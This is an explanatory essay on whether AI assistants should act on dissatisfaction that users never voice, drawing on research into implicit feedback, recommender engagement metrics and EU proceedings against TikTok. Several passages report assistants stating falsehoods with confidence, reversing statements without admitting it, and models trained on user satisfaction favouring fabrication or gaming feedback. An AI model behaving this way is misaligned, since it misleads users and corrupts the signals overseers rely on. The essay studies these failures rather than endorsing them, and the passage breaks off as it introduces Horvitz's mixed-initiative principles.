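# Should AI assistants act on dissatisfaction that users never voice?

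## What unvoiced dissatisfaction is and how systems infer it

Unvoiced dissatisfaction is a user's unstated sense that a response or a service failed them. It arises with search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants because few people complain about a poor result. Instead, they reword the request, go quiet, undo what the assistant did, or leave. Companies log this behaviour, and software can use the logs to estimate whether a particular user was dissatisfied. This estimate is called inferred dissatisfaction, and it may be wrong. Researchers and designers disagree about whether an assistant should act on it, take users at their word, or ask them.

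Evidence of unvoiced dissatisfaction can be slight. In an invented example, a tenant asks an assistant to email her landlord about a broken boiler, and it writes four formal paragraphs. She rephrases her request, saying the email should mention that the boiler has been off since Tuesday and that she wants a date for the repair. The assistant writes a second draft half as long. She types "ok thank you" and closes the window.

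| What she does | What a system could infer | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the email | Nothing yet, since she has no reply to react to | She needs an email |
| Asks again in other words | The first draft missed the point | Reading a draft reminded her of details she had left out |
| Replies in three words | She has given up and is being civil about it | The draft is fine and she is grateful |
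| Leaves | She will write the email herself, or try another assistant | She is busy sending it |

The log fits both columns equally well, though if anything the three-word reply favours the innocent one. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts students' messages to ChatGPT into types, notes that short thanks like this often end successful exchanges. But they don't always, so the tenant may still have thanked the assistant and then written the email herself.

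### Dissatisfaction, silent failure and unhappiness

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) defines dissatisfaction as an emotional reaction to a response that the user perceives as failing their intent, preferences or needs. Dissatisfaction in this sense is always about a particular response, and it requires the user to notice a problem. It also differs from the mood of a message, since a user may be cheerful despite getting nothing useful or curt despite getting everything they needed.

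A silent failure is a response that fails the user without any overt sign from them. The user may be annoyed but keep quiet, or may not have noticed the failure. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model detected some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Not all of these users were unhappy. The most frequent type of silent failure, which they call the walkaway, is an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation, and a dissatisfied user might well leave that way. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines another common type, the confidence trap, as one in which the AI presents wrong information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it, so there is no dissatisfaction to infer.

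Potts and Sudhof also ran 2,000 of the old requests through newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and they report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. That second finding is much less informative than the drop in failures, because no user read the new replies and could have objected to them.

User satisfaction can diverge from the quality of service in an experiment as well as in logs. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants liked genuine answers best but were more satisfied with hallucinated (fabricated) answers than with refusals. Training that rewarded only satisfaction would therefore favour fabrication over refusal.

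A user's unhappiness may also come from their life rather than from the assistant's work. The tenant has been without heating since Tuesday and may be furious with her landlord, but software that detects anger in her messages could easily attribute it to the assistant's draft. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of developers at Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) list stress and personality among the things that affect what users write to an assistant.

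Unvoiced dissatisfaction is a user's unstated negative reaction to an assistant's response. Systems that infer it from users' reactions can't detect silent failures, which users don't notice, so a contented user may still be badly served. These systems can also raise false alarms by mistaking a user's general unhappiness for dissatisfaction with the response. Inferring moods from messages also raises a privacy concern, because the company learns about the person as well as its product.

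### The signals

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint or a survey answer. An implicit signal is behaviour that the user did not mean as feedback but that someone else reads as evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

Researchers don't apply this distinction strictly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as implicit feedback, along with messages that simply tell the model it was wrong. A user who writes "that's wrong" has voiced dissatisfaction, even if they wrote it to get a better answer and never used a rating button. A lot of research on "implicit feedback" therefore concerns dissatisfaction that users have voiced, and its results may not apply to users who say nothing.

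Rephrasing is perhaps the most familiar signal. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya et al., 2024) sorts feedback in chats into five types: repeating or rephrasing, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without one, asking for something the reply should have contained, and praise. Rephrasing and asking for missing content were the most frequent. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), which covers an earlier generation of conversational assistants, pairs rephrasing with interruption. Developers can use the interruption to identify what to fix and the reworded request to learn how to fix it.

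Most dissatisfied users do something less conspicuous than repeating themselves, though. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 511 replies that had disappointed 107 ChatGPT users, along with the conversations and the users' recollections. Reusing the prompt, with or without small changes, made up about 9% of what users did next, while restating the request with more detail, context or conditions made up 38%. A more detailed request looks much like an ordinary next instruction, which is why the tenant's second request is so hard to interpret.

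The clearest rules for corrections come from work on coding agents, which write and edit software for developers. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates such developers from recorded sessions, counts a message as pushback if the person corrects the agent, rejects its work, interrupts it, or changes course because of what it did. It also counts questions that doubt one of the agent's choices. It does not count giving the next step after finished work, asking for an explanation, or adding information that the agent could not have had. The tenant's "since Tuesday" is information of that last kind, so under these rules her second message may not be a complaint.

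Undoing an agent's work leaves firmer evidence than words do, because software can compare what the agent wrote with what the user kept. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, made this comparison for almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging. About 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved work, and developers threw out roughly 30% (agents or developers rewrote the rest). Keeping the work is weak evidence of being pleased with it, however. Survival was higher, at 65%, in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything, which could mean that the code was better or that those developers checked less. Baumann and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

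In the same data, users pushed back or interrupted in about half of all turns, yet an AI judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of 50 or more out of 100. Pushing back seems to be a normal part of working with an agent. A single correction is a far more reliable sign of an unsatisfactory step than of a failed session.

Shorter messages are a subtler signal. In one example from Saito and colleagues, a user asks for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, reads the result and answers with one word, "SHORTER". The researchers compared two groups of dissatisfied messages. The first group stood out more clearly when shown with the user's previous message, while the second stood out under every condition tested. Messages in the first group averaged 10.4 words, and those in the second averaged 27.6. The groups held only 30 and 24 messages, so the evidence is weak, but it is plausible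 that a short message may reveal little unless the user had been writing longer ones. Developers have also tested longer replies as a sign of satisfaction. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested whether users replied, and at what length, as a sign that the chatbot's last message was good.

Users with a choice of models can also switch, perhaps because the answer was poor, they want a faster model, or they are curious about another. They can also abandon the conversation, leaving without another click or message. Abandonment is the most ambiguous signal, since people also leave when they have what they needed, which search researchers call good abandonment. In Potts and Sudhof's sample, 63% of conversations contained only one user message, so in most conversations the only reaction the software could observe was the user leaving.

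A working detector has to combine such signals somehow. *TRACE* (2026) describes one way. Each type of signal has a weight: 1.0 for those the system treats as explicit, 0.8 for strong implicit ones and 0.5 for medium ones. The detector multiplies each weight by its confidence that the signal is present, and the session's score is the largest product:

*c* = max over signals *s* of (*w*ₛ × conf*ₛ*)

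A session that scores 0.7 or more, or that contains any explicit signal, goes on to a stage that looks for the cause. A strong implicit signal therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.875 to reach the threshold. Medium signals alone can never reach it, however many there are, because the formula takes the largest product rather than the sum. *TRACE* also lists abruptly ending a session as an explicit signal, like a thumbs-down, which seems too confident. If the detector judged that the tenant had closed the window abruptly, it would flag her session even if she had left to send the email.

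### Why people say nothing

Complaining takes effort and brings the user little benefit. Explicit ratings are scarce, which Nam and colleagues attribute to users having no real reason to interrupt their work. The tenant could explain what was wrong with the draft, but she could probably fix it herself in the same time. Kim and colleagues collected replies that had disappointed users and found that, for about a third of them, users didn't try to fix the problem. Some ended the conversation there. People who knew little about language models were more likely to do nothing or to send much the same prompt again. If that pattern is general, the users who most need help are also the ones whose dissatisfaction is hardest to detect.

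Most users can also leave an assistant just by closing a browser tab. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), argued that people who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). When leaving is easy, people tend to complain less, while loyalty makes them slower to leave and more likely to complain. If a user leaves without complaining, the firm knows that somebody left but has to guess why.

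Hirschman's account fits some kinds of voice better than others. People correct assistants far more readily than they rate them, which is unsurprising because a correction inside the chat brings a new reply within seconds, while a thumbs-down rarely brings the user any visible benefit. *When chatbots fail* (Zhang, Liang and Wu, 2024) found that people coped with a chatbot's failure by seeking support, tackling the problem, accepting the failure or withdrawing. A company would hear little from anyone who accepted the failure or withdrew.

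The third explanation is politeness, and the best-known evidence for it predates modern assistants. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) started from the observation that a person who asks "how did I do?" gets kinder answers than a third party who asks about them. In two studies of 30 people each, one with text-based computers and one with computers that had voices, a computer taught participants facts, tested them, marked the test and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, answering on the same computer, on an identical computer elsewhere or on paper. In both studies, people who answered on the same computer rated it more highly, and their ratings varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of polite rather than candid answers.

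*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the original scores for the text version as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, with ten people in each group. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, without the paper condition, and both groups averaged 5.7. This may mean that people no longer see desktop computers as social beings. Heyselaar also allows that people may now assume all computers are connected, in which case they could have been equally polite on both machines.

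Neither result settles much about today's assistants, which talk far more like people than those desktops did. The experiment also measured what people say when a computer asks about itself, not whether they would volunteer a complaint, so it is more relevant to asking users for feedback than to their silence. Survey evidence on chatbots is mixed. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reported a survey by the company Tidio in which most people stayed polite to AI even when frustrated, while Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one. Politeness probably keeps some people quiet, but most of the silence would occur without it because complaining takes effort and leaving is easy.

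### Four uses of the inference

A company that has inferred that a user is dissatisfied can use that inference in four distinct ways, and an argument for one may not support the others.

It can *measure*, which means counting the inferences across many users. The tenant's reworded request adds one to a tally of letters that users had to ask for twice, and nothing in her own chat changes. Nam and colleagues did this when they ran automatic sentiment analysis on messages from 372 developers. The analysis found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of interactions, which gave them many more examples of success and frustration to study than the ratings did.

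An assistant can *adapt*, changing its behaviour without saying so. After the second request, it might keep every later letter to the tenant short and plain. If it has guessed right, she gets what she wanted without having to explain herself. But if only the missing date bothered her, and her next letter is a formal notice that needs four paragraphs, the assistant will make it too short and she won't know why.

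The assistant can *ask* her, "Was the first draft too formal?" She can answer in a moment and can say that the tone was fine, but the question interrupts her when her flat is cold and she has an email to send.

The company can also *train* a model, rewarding it when users show less of the behaviour that the company reads as discontent. The tenant's two drafts might become a training example in which the short letter is preferred, and this would then affect people who would have preferred the long one. The *GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes a similar case. A router chose which of several models would answer each request, and OpenAI continuously trained it on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

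Mistaken inferences can have more serious consequences when an agent acts through a user's own accounts. If the agent wrongly inferred that the tenant was unhappy with her email, it could send the landlord another one, and she could not take it back.

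## What recommender systems learned from dwell time and abandonment

Companies trained software on implicit signals long before they had AI assistants. Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show each person. People seldom rate what they see, so these systems learn mostly from behaviour, including dwell time, which is how long someone stays on an item before moving on. Behaviour is a good predictor of what people will watch next, but a much less reliable one of whether they are glad they watched it.

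### From behaviour to a ranking

A feed typically ranks items in four steps. The company logs events such as likes, replies and the seconds spent on each item. A model trained on those logs predicts how likely each event is for every item the user might see next. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has set and adds up the results to get the item's score. It then shows the items with the highest scores first.

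score of an item = sum over events *e* of (*w*ₑ × probability of *e*)

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's recommender system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

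Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler opens a feed while she waits for her landlord to answer. The system has to rank a plumber's guide to restarting a boiler and a video of a landlord and a tenant shouting at each other. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 2, and the company is deciding how much weight to give two minutes spent on a post.

| | Boiler guide | Shouting match |
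|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a two-minute stay | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Score if a stay has a weight of 0.1 | **0.145** | 0.130 |
| Score if a stay has a weight of 1 | 0.190 | **0.310** |

The order reverses once the weight on dwell time passes 0.2. The tenant and the predictions about her are unchanged, so the reversal comes only from how much the company values a long look.

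This formula has no term for dissatisfaction. If she scrolls straight past the shouting match, the model will predict less engagement with similar videos and rank them lower in her feed, so the system in effect treats discontent as a lack of engagement. That works for boredom but fails when someone watches to the end and wishes she hadn't, because her two minutes of viewing raise the score of the next similar video.

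The ranking also influences the behaviour that the company logs next. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which people's behaviour becomes training data for the algorithm, which then determines what they see and can react to. One of its examples is MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to unknown artists' songs, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got ahead early stayed ahead, the winners differed widely between identical settings, and a song's quality poorly predicted its popularity. An item may therefore get little engagement just because it started near the bottom, which is another reason not to read a lack of engagement as dislike.

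### Why clicks gave way to dwell time

Recommender systems moved from measuring clicks to measuring time because users click before seeing the item. A click therefore mostly measures the appeal of the headline or thumbnail, and a misleading title can get as many clicks as an honest one. In 2012 YouTube changed its ranking to favour videos that kept people watching over those that only got clicks. In *Beyond Clicks* (2014), Yi and colleagues at Yahoo made the same argument for articles and used dwell time to personalize what readers saw.

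Raw dwell times are not directly comparable, though. Half a minute could be a full reading of a short item on a phone or an early exit from a long one on a computer. A fixed threshold, such as two minutes, favours items that take at least that long to get through. Yi and colleagues therefore normalized dwell time across devices and contexts, so that the system compared each visit with similar visits.

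Search engines had a different problem, because people who search usually want to finish quickly. Engineers generally took abandonment as a sign that the results were bad, but Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that the results page itself often meets the need. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather, for example, can read the temperature there and leave. Counting every abandonment as a failure would therefore penalize pages that had answered the question. Li and colleagues examined abandoned searches from phones and computers in three locales. Potentially good abandonments made up a significant share everywhere and were more common on phones. The kinds of question behind them varied a good deal between places and devices, so no single correction would have fixed the metric.

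Dwell time improves on clicks because it measures behavior after the user has seen the item. As with clicks, using it still requires assuming that people do what they want to do.

### Two selves in one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of what happens when users' consumption doesn't reflect what they want. It compares the feed to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more or may hope the host will move the bowl, but a host who goes only by what the guest ate will refill it.

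In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. This self gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item it remains interested with probability *q*. It could instead get a value *W* by doing something else with the time.

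A session then has two stretches. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* per item. After that the impulsive self may carry on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each of these costs the user *W*, because she gets nothing from it and could have been elsewhere. Adding the two stretches gives:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

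expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The term with *p* adds to the first line and subtracts from the second, so engagement can rise while welfare falls. For example, suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.9) | 10 | 5 |
| Strong impulsive pull (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
| No impulsive pull, longer interest (*p* = 0, *q* ≈ 0.93) | 14 | 7 |

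Switching from the feed in the top row to either of the others would raise session length from 10 items to 14. One switch would make the user slightly happier and the other would remove most of the benefit, but a company that measured only session length couldn't tell which had happened.

The model also explains why some people use an app heavily and then delete it. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it stays away if it expects a visit to do more harm than good. In the example, this happens once *p* passes five-sixths, when sessions average 15 items. Sessions lengthen as *p* rises to that point, then drop to zero just beyond it. If the company can change only *p*, the setting that maximizes engagement is always the one that leaves the user with no net benefit. In Hirschman's terms, the user exits without voice, and her lengthening sessions make her look increasingly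 satisfied until she leaves.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on the company being greedy. They also assume, more contestably, that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Someone who likes an hour of aimless scrolling could fairly object that this preference is as real as any other. The model also allows engagement to be good for users. In one example, more tempting content is also more enjoyable, so welfare rises with engagement up to a point and then falls. Real companies also log far more than session length, and the problem gets easier if some of that other data tracks what users think on reflection.

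Lerman gives a reason to expect that most of what recommender systems learn from behaviour does not reflect users' considered judgements. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person. They are therefore easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. This argument is theoretical, but it implies that people asked to think about their feeds would choose different content from what the algorithm shows them, which can be tested.

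### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues ran that test on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each user's personalized timeline while hiding the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

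The table compares the engagement ranking with the chronological one. Differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of the engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
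| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so judging by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, users preferred it only very slightly to chronological order overall, a modest result for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement. For political tweets, they preferred chronological order. These findings don't prove that people dislike what the algorithm shows them, because stated and revealed preferences clearly conflict only on politics.

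Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of what people want. Some participants may have said no to an angry political tweet because that answer is more respectable. The researchers also acknowledge that judging about twenty tweets in a row is tiring and unlike ordinary scrolling, and that their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking, and it left readers happier. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It seems that people still want to see their opponents criticized even when they choose deliberately. The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per person, half of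 them already picked for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might do better. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility substantially without filling the timeline with tweets from the reader's own side.

### What personalization gains

People's behaviour carries information about what they like, and the largest recent test of this comes from Netflix. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, analysed an experiment on about 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025 in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every update as engineers released it. Some of the updates changed the weights on plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings, much as in the boiler example.

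Subscribers with the updated system watched for 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. They also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter). They found more titles they liked, but the average title was about as good a match as before, and very slightly worse on a couple of measures. Aridor and colleagues suggest that subscribers were also playing marginal titles they would otherwise have skipped.

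These gains are small, but they came from two months of routine adjustments to a system that Netflix had been improving for twenty years. The thumbs ratings matter most because they are explicit feedback. If the updates had only made the service harder to stop watching, viewing hours could have risen without any increase in approval. But nobody asked subscribers whether they were glad of the extra viewing, and Netflix chose its engagement signals as proxies for keeping members, which is not quite the same as pleasing them.

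Having personalization at all probably brings more benefit than refining it for two months. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalized rankings with a single bestseller list for everyone. Consumers gained substantially from personalization, though some gained much more than others. A rule against using behaviour would remove those gains along with the harms.

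### The European case against TikTok

European regulators are now directly challenging the use of viewing time. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and take effective measures against those risks (Article 35). The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, as IT-Online reported, and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026.

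The February findings concern addictive design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission says that a constant supply of new content puts users on "autopilot", and that TikTok disregarded indicators of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A ranking based on engagement would count the same late-night viewing in a video's favour. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

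After findings in July on the protection of minors, the European Commission objected on 6 November to how TikTok ranks videos. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed supplies, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because they see the harm in the repetition rather than in any single clip. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

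The European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences and to stop relying on viewing time, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The Commission's investigators found that the effect of TikTok's "not interested" button wears off after a while.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), published three days after the November announcement, describes the findings as preliminary. TikTok calls them "fundamentally inaccurate" and may examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission decides against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. This rule is milder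 than the one it wants for TikTok, because platforms could still use viewing time alongside other kinds of signals.

Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. Martin reports that the investigators had TikTok's internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but are keeping their specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. An earlier alarm about rabbit holes is a reason for some caution. Milli and colleagues note that many people blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading users to extreme political channels, until later studies found that users often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. That explanation probably fits TikTok less well, because its main feed depends much less on whom people follow.

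Explicit preferences also may not protect the users the Commission is most worried about. A teenager with an eating disorder might well say she wants more videos about dieting. Replacing viewing time with stated wishes does more for people who regret what they watch than for people who want something that harms them.

### What carries over to assistants

Good abandonment happens with assistants in almost the same way, since people stop asking once they have a good answer. A company that trained its assistant to reduce abandonment would reward replies that keep people talking, including incomplete ones.

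Detectors of dissatisfaction with assistants also rely on arbitrary weights. Changing one weight in a detector such as *TRACE* can reclassify thousands of users as dissatisfied without any new information about them, as with the two posts in the tenant's feed. The weights need some outside check, which in both the Twitter and the Netflix research came from users' own judgements. A fall in rephrasing, for instance, might mean that an assistant has improved or that its users have stopped trying, and more data on rephrasing won't show which.

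Users also learn what the system responds to. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommendations and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Others do the same to tune their own feeds. The sample is small and came from an online panel, but it shows that behaviour stops being an implicit signal once people know the system uses it. If the tenant notices that rewording a request gets her a shorter letter, she may start to reword requests just to get shorter letters.

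Other lessons fit assistants badly, chiefly because an assistant writes its own content, while a feed chooses among things other people have made. If the tenant scrolls past a video, the feed can show her a different one without knowing what was wrong with the first. An assistant has to write a new draft, so it needs to know whether the fault was the length, the tone or the missing date. If it guesses correctly, it can fix exactly that fault, which no feed can do. But writing its own content also makes the problem of temptation worse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from an ocean of content to a host who can engineer the perfect chip. A feed is still limited to existing posts, whereas a language model can write tempting content to order, which creates more room for feedback gaming.

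An assistant usually has less evidence about each person as well. Someone who scrolls for an evening may react to hundreds of short videos, so one misread pause hardly matters. The tenant has asked for only one email, so if the assistant wrongly concludes from a single reworded request that she likes short letters, it has no other requests to average out the mistake. It is safer for a company to use sparse behaviour to measure satisfaction across many users than for an assistant to use it to adapt to one person.

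A recommender can also do nothing, though feeds rarely do because they always have another slot to fill. Uğurel and Yabe propose this option for software that recommends outings. Their system would suggest a trip only if the estimated probability that its benefits cover its costs passes a set threshold. Otherwise, it could suggest something safer or make no suggestion. An assistant that guesses a user is dissatisfied could likewise change the next letter only if it had good reason to think the change would help.

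How well the two-selves model applies depends on what the person is doing. The tenant has little temptation to request a fifth draft of an email about a boiler, so a long session more likely means she is having trouble than enjoying herself, whereas on a feed it would count as a sign of enjoyment. Someone who talks to an assistant for company or amusement is more like a TikTok user. A company that applied the same rule about session length to both would misjudge one of them.

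Finally, an assistant can ask users what was wrong with a response. Feeds have satisfaction surveys and "not interested" buttons, but Milli and colleagues observe that platforms rarely get such answers, so engagement remains the main target for ranking. An assistant is already in a conversation, so it can ask in one line and the user can name the fault. If the tenant is willing to answer, an assistant could find out in a few seconds what was wrong with its four paragraphs, whereas a feed could go on for months misreading the two minutes she spent on the shouting match.

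## The case for acting on inferred dissatisfaction

One answer is that an assistant should respond to probable dissatisfaction without waiting for a complaint. People expect this of anyone who helps them in person. A good waiter comes over when a diner pushes a plate away after two bites, even if the diner says nothing, and a good teacher watches students' faces as well as their raised hands.

Waiting for complaints also favours the people who make them. Kim and colleagues found that less knowledgeable users more often do nothing about a disappointing reply. Potts and Sudhof found that, of the ten most common kinds of conversation they examined, software development was most strongly associated with failures that users objected to. They attribute this to experts, who can spot mistakes and are inclined to point them out. A company that fixes only what people complain about will therefore improve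 its assistant for programmers, but perhaps not for someone writing to her landlord.

Reading "ok thank you" as satisfaction is also an inference, and it can also be wrong. If the tenant disliked the formal first draft and the assistant learns nothing from her second request, her next letter will be just as formal.

### How much failure goes unmentioned

The main evidence that most failures draw no complaint is Potts and Sudhof's study of WildChat, a public collection of just over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations with identifying details removed. Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 of the English conversations, after excluding immediate refusals and conversations marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. An AI model found a failure in 62,557 of the sampled conversations.

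| What the user did about the failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Did not react (invisible) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Reacted (visible) | 7,632 | 12% |
| Reacted to one failure but not another (mixed) | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a system relying on overt signs would catch only 12% of failures. That figure is a little low, because users also reacted to something in the mixed conversations. Including those raises it to 21%, but the system would still miss about four in five failed conversations.

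The study sorts these failures into eight types, and a conversation can have more than one.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops, with the problem unsolved and no complaint |
| Silent mismatch | The reply is plausible but serves a different goal from the user's |
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with what the user wanted |
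| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting, and the assistant keeps giving much the same reply |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
| Partial recovery | The user or the assistant notices a problem, but the repair is incomplete |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal goes unmet for no identifiable reason |

The walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap are the most common, and each outnumbers all the visible failures. Only ten conversations were in the mystery category.

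To label the conversations, three AI models first tagged each one with signals from a list of 63. Of these signals, 50 describe the assistant's behaviour, such as contradicting itself, and 13 describe the user's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, without seeing the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed.

Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it made AI judges agree. On a test sample, Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same failure label 94% of the time when they worked from the reports and 86% when they worked from the conversations. For the walkaway, the most common type of failure in the study, the figures were 91% and 49%, and agreement from the conversations was only slightly better than chance. But two judges who read the same report will tend to agree even if it summarizes the conversation wrongly.

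### What the 79% can support

Nobody asked the users, so the study can't show how much of the 79% was unvoiced annoyance and how much was failure that nobody noticed.

The study counts a restated request as a visible reaction, along with corrections and expressions of frustration. But rephrasing is also one of the main signals used to detect unvoiced dissatisfaction. The failures the study classes as invisible are therefore largely those in which the user did nothing a detector could pick up, apart from leaving. So the 79% figure is a better argument for checking the assistant's answers than for studying the user's reactions.

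Conversation length matters even more. In the 63% of conversations with a single user message, any failure is invisible almost by definition, because the user wrote nothing after the reply. Some of the apparent walkaways may also be "good abandonment", where the user leaves because the reply gave them what they needed.

Potts and Sudhof anticipate this objection. They report that half of the failures in longer conversations were still invisible, and conclude that one-message conversations don't account for most of the invisible failures. That conclusion seems inconsistent with their totals. Users reacted to a failure in only 13,189 conversations. If users reacted to half of the failures in longer conversations, those conversations can contain only about 13,000 invisible failures. The other 36,000 or so, nearly three-quarters of all invisible failures, must come from one-message conversations.

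Their better reply is that most conversations have only one message, so the quality of that single answer matters a great deal, whether or not anyone would have complained about it. Even in longer conversations, where users had the chance to complain, they let every failure pass in 50% of the conversations that had any. This is the fairer figure for the argument, and it's enough to show that complaints are a poor guide to how well an assistant is doing.

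When Potts and Sudhof re-ran old one-message requests on four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, with a similar mix of failure types. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of its replies, up from 17.2% in the originals, a change that would have affected the tenant. The AI judges agreed poorly, though, on what counted as too much.

The lower failure rate weakens the case for acting on any single sign of dissatisfaction. A user who goes quiet is much less likely to be unhappy when fewer than one reply in ten fails than when four in ten do. A company also can't easily use the study's method on its newest model, because Potts and Sudhof used a judge far more capable than the models it judged. They acknowledge that real-time monitoring of the best models would lack that advantage.

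### How sure an assistant should be

An assistant that acted on every suspicion would be unbearable, so this view needs a rule for how strong a suspicion must be before the assistant acts. The usual rule comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which worked out when software should offer help that nobody had requested. Mutlu teaches it to interaction design students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

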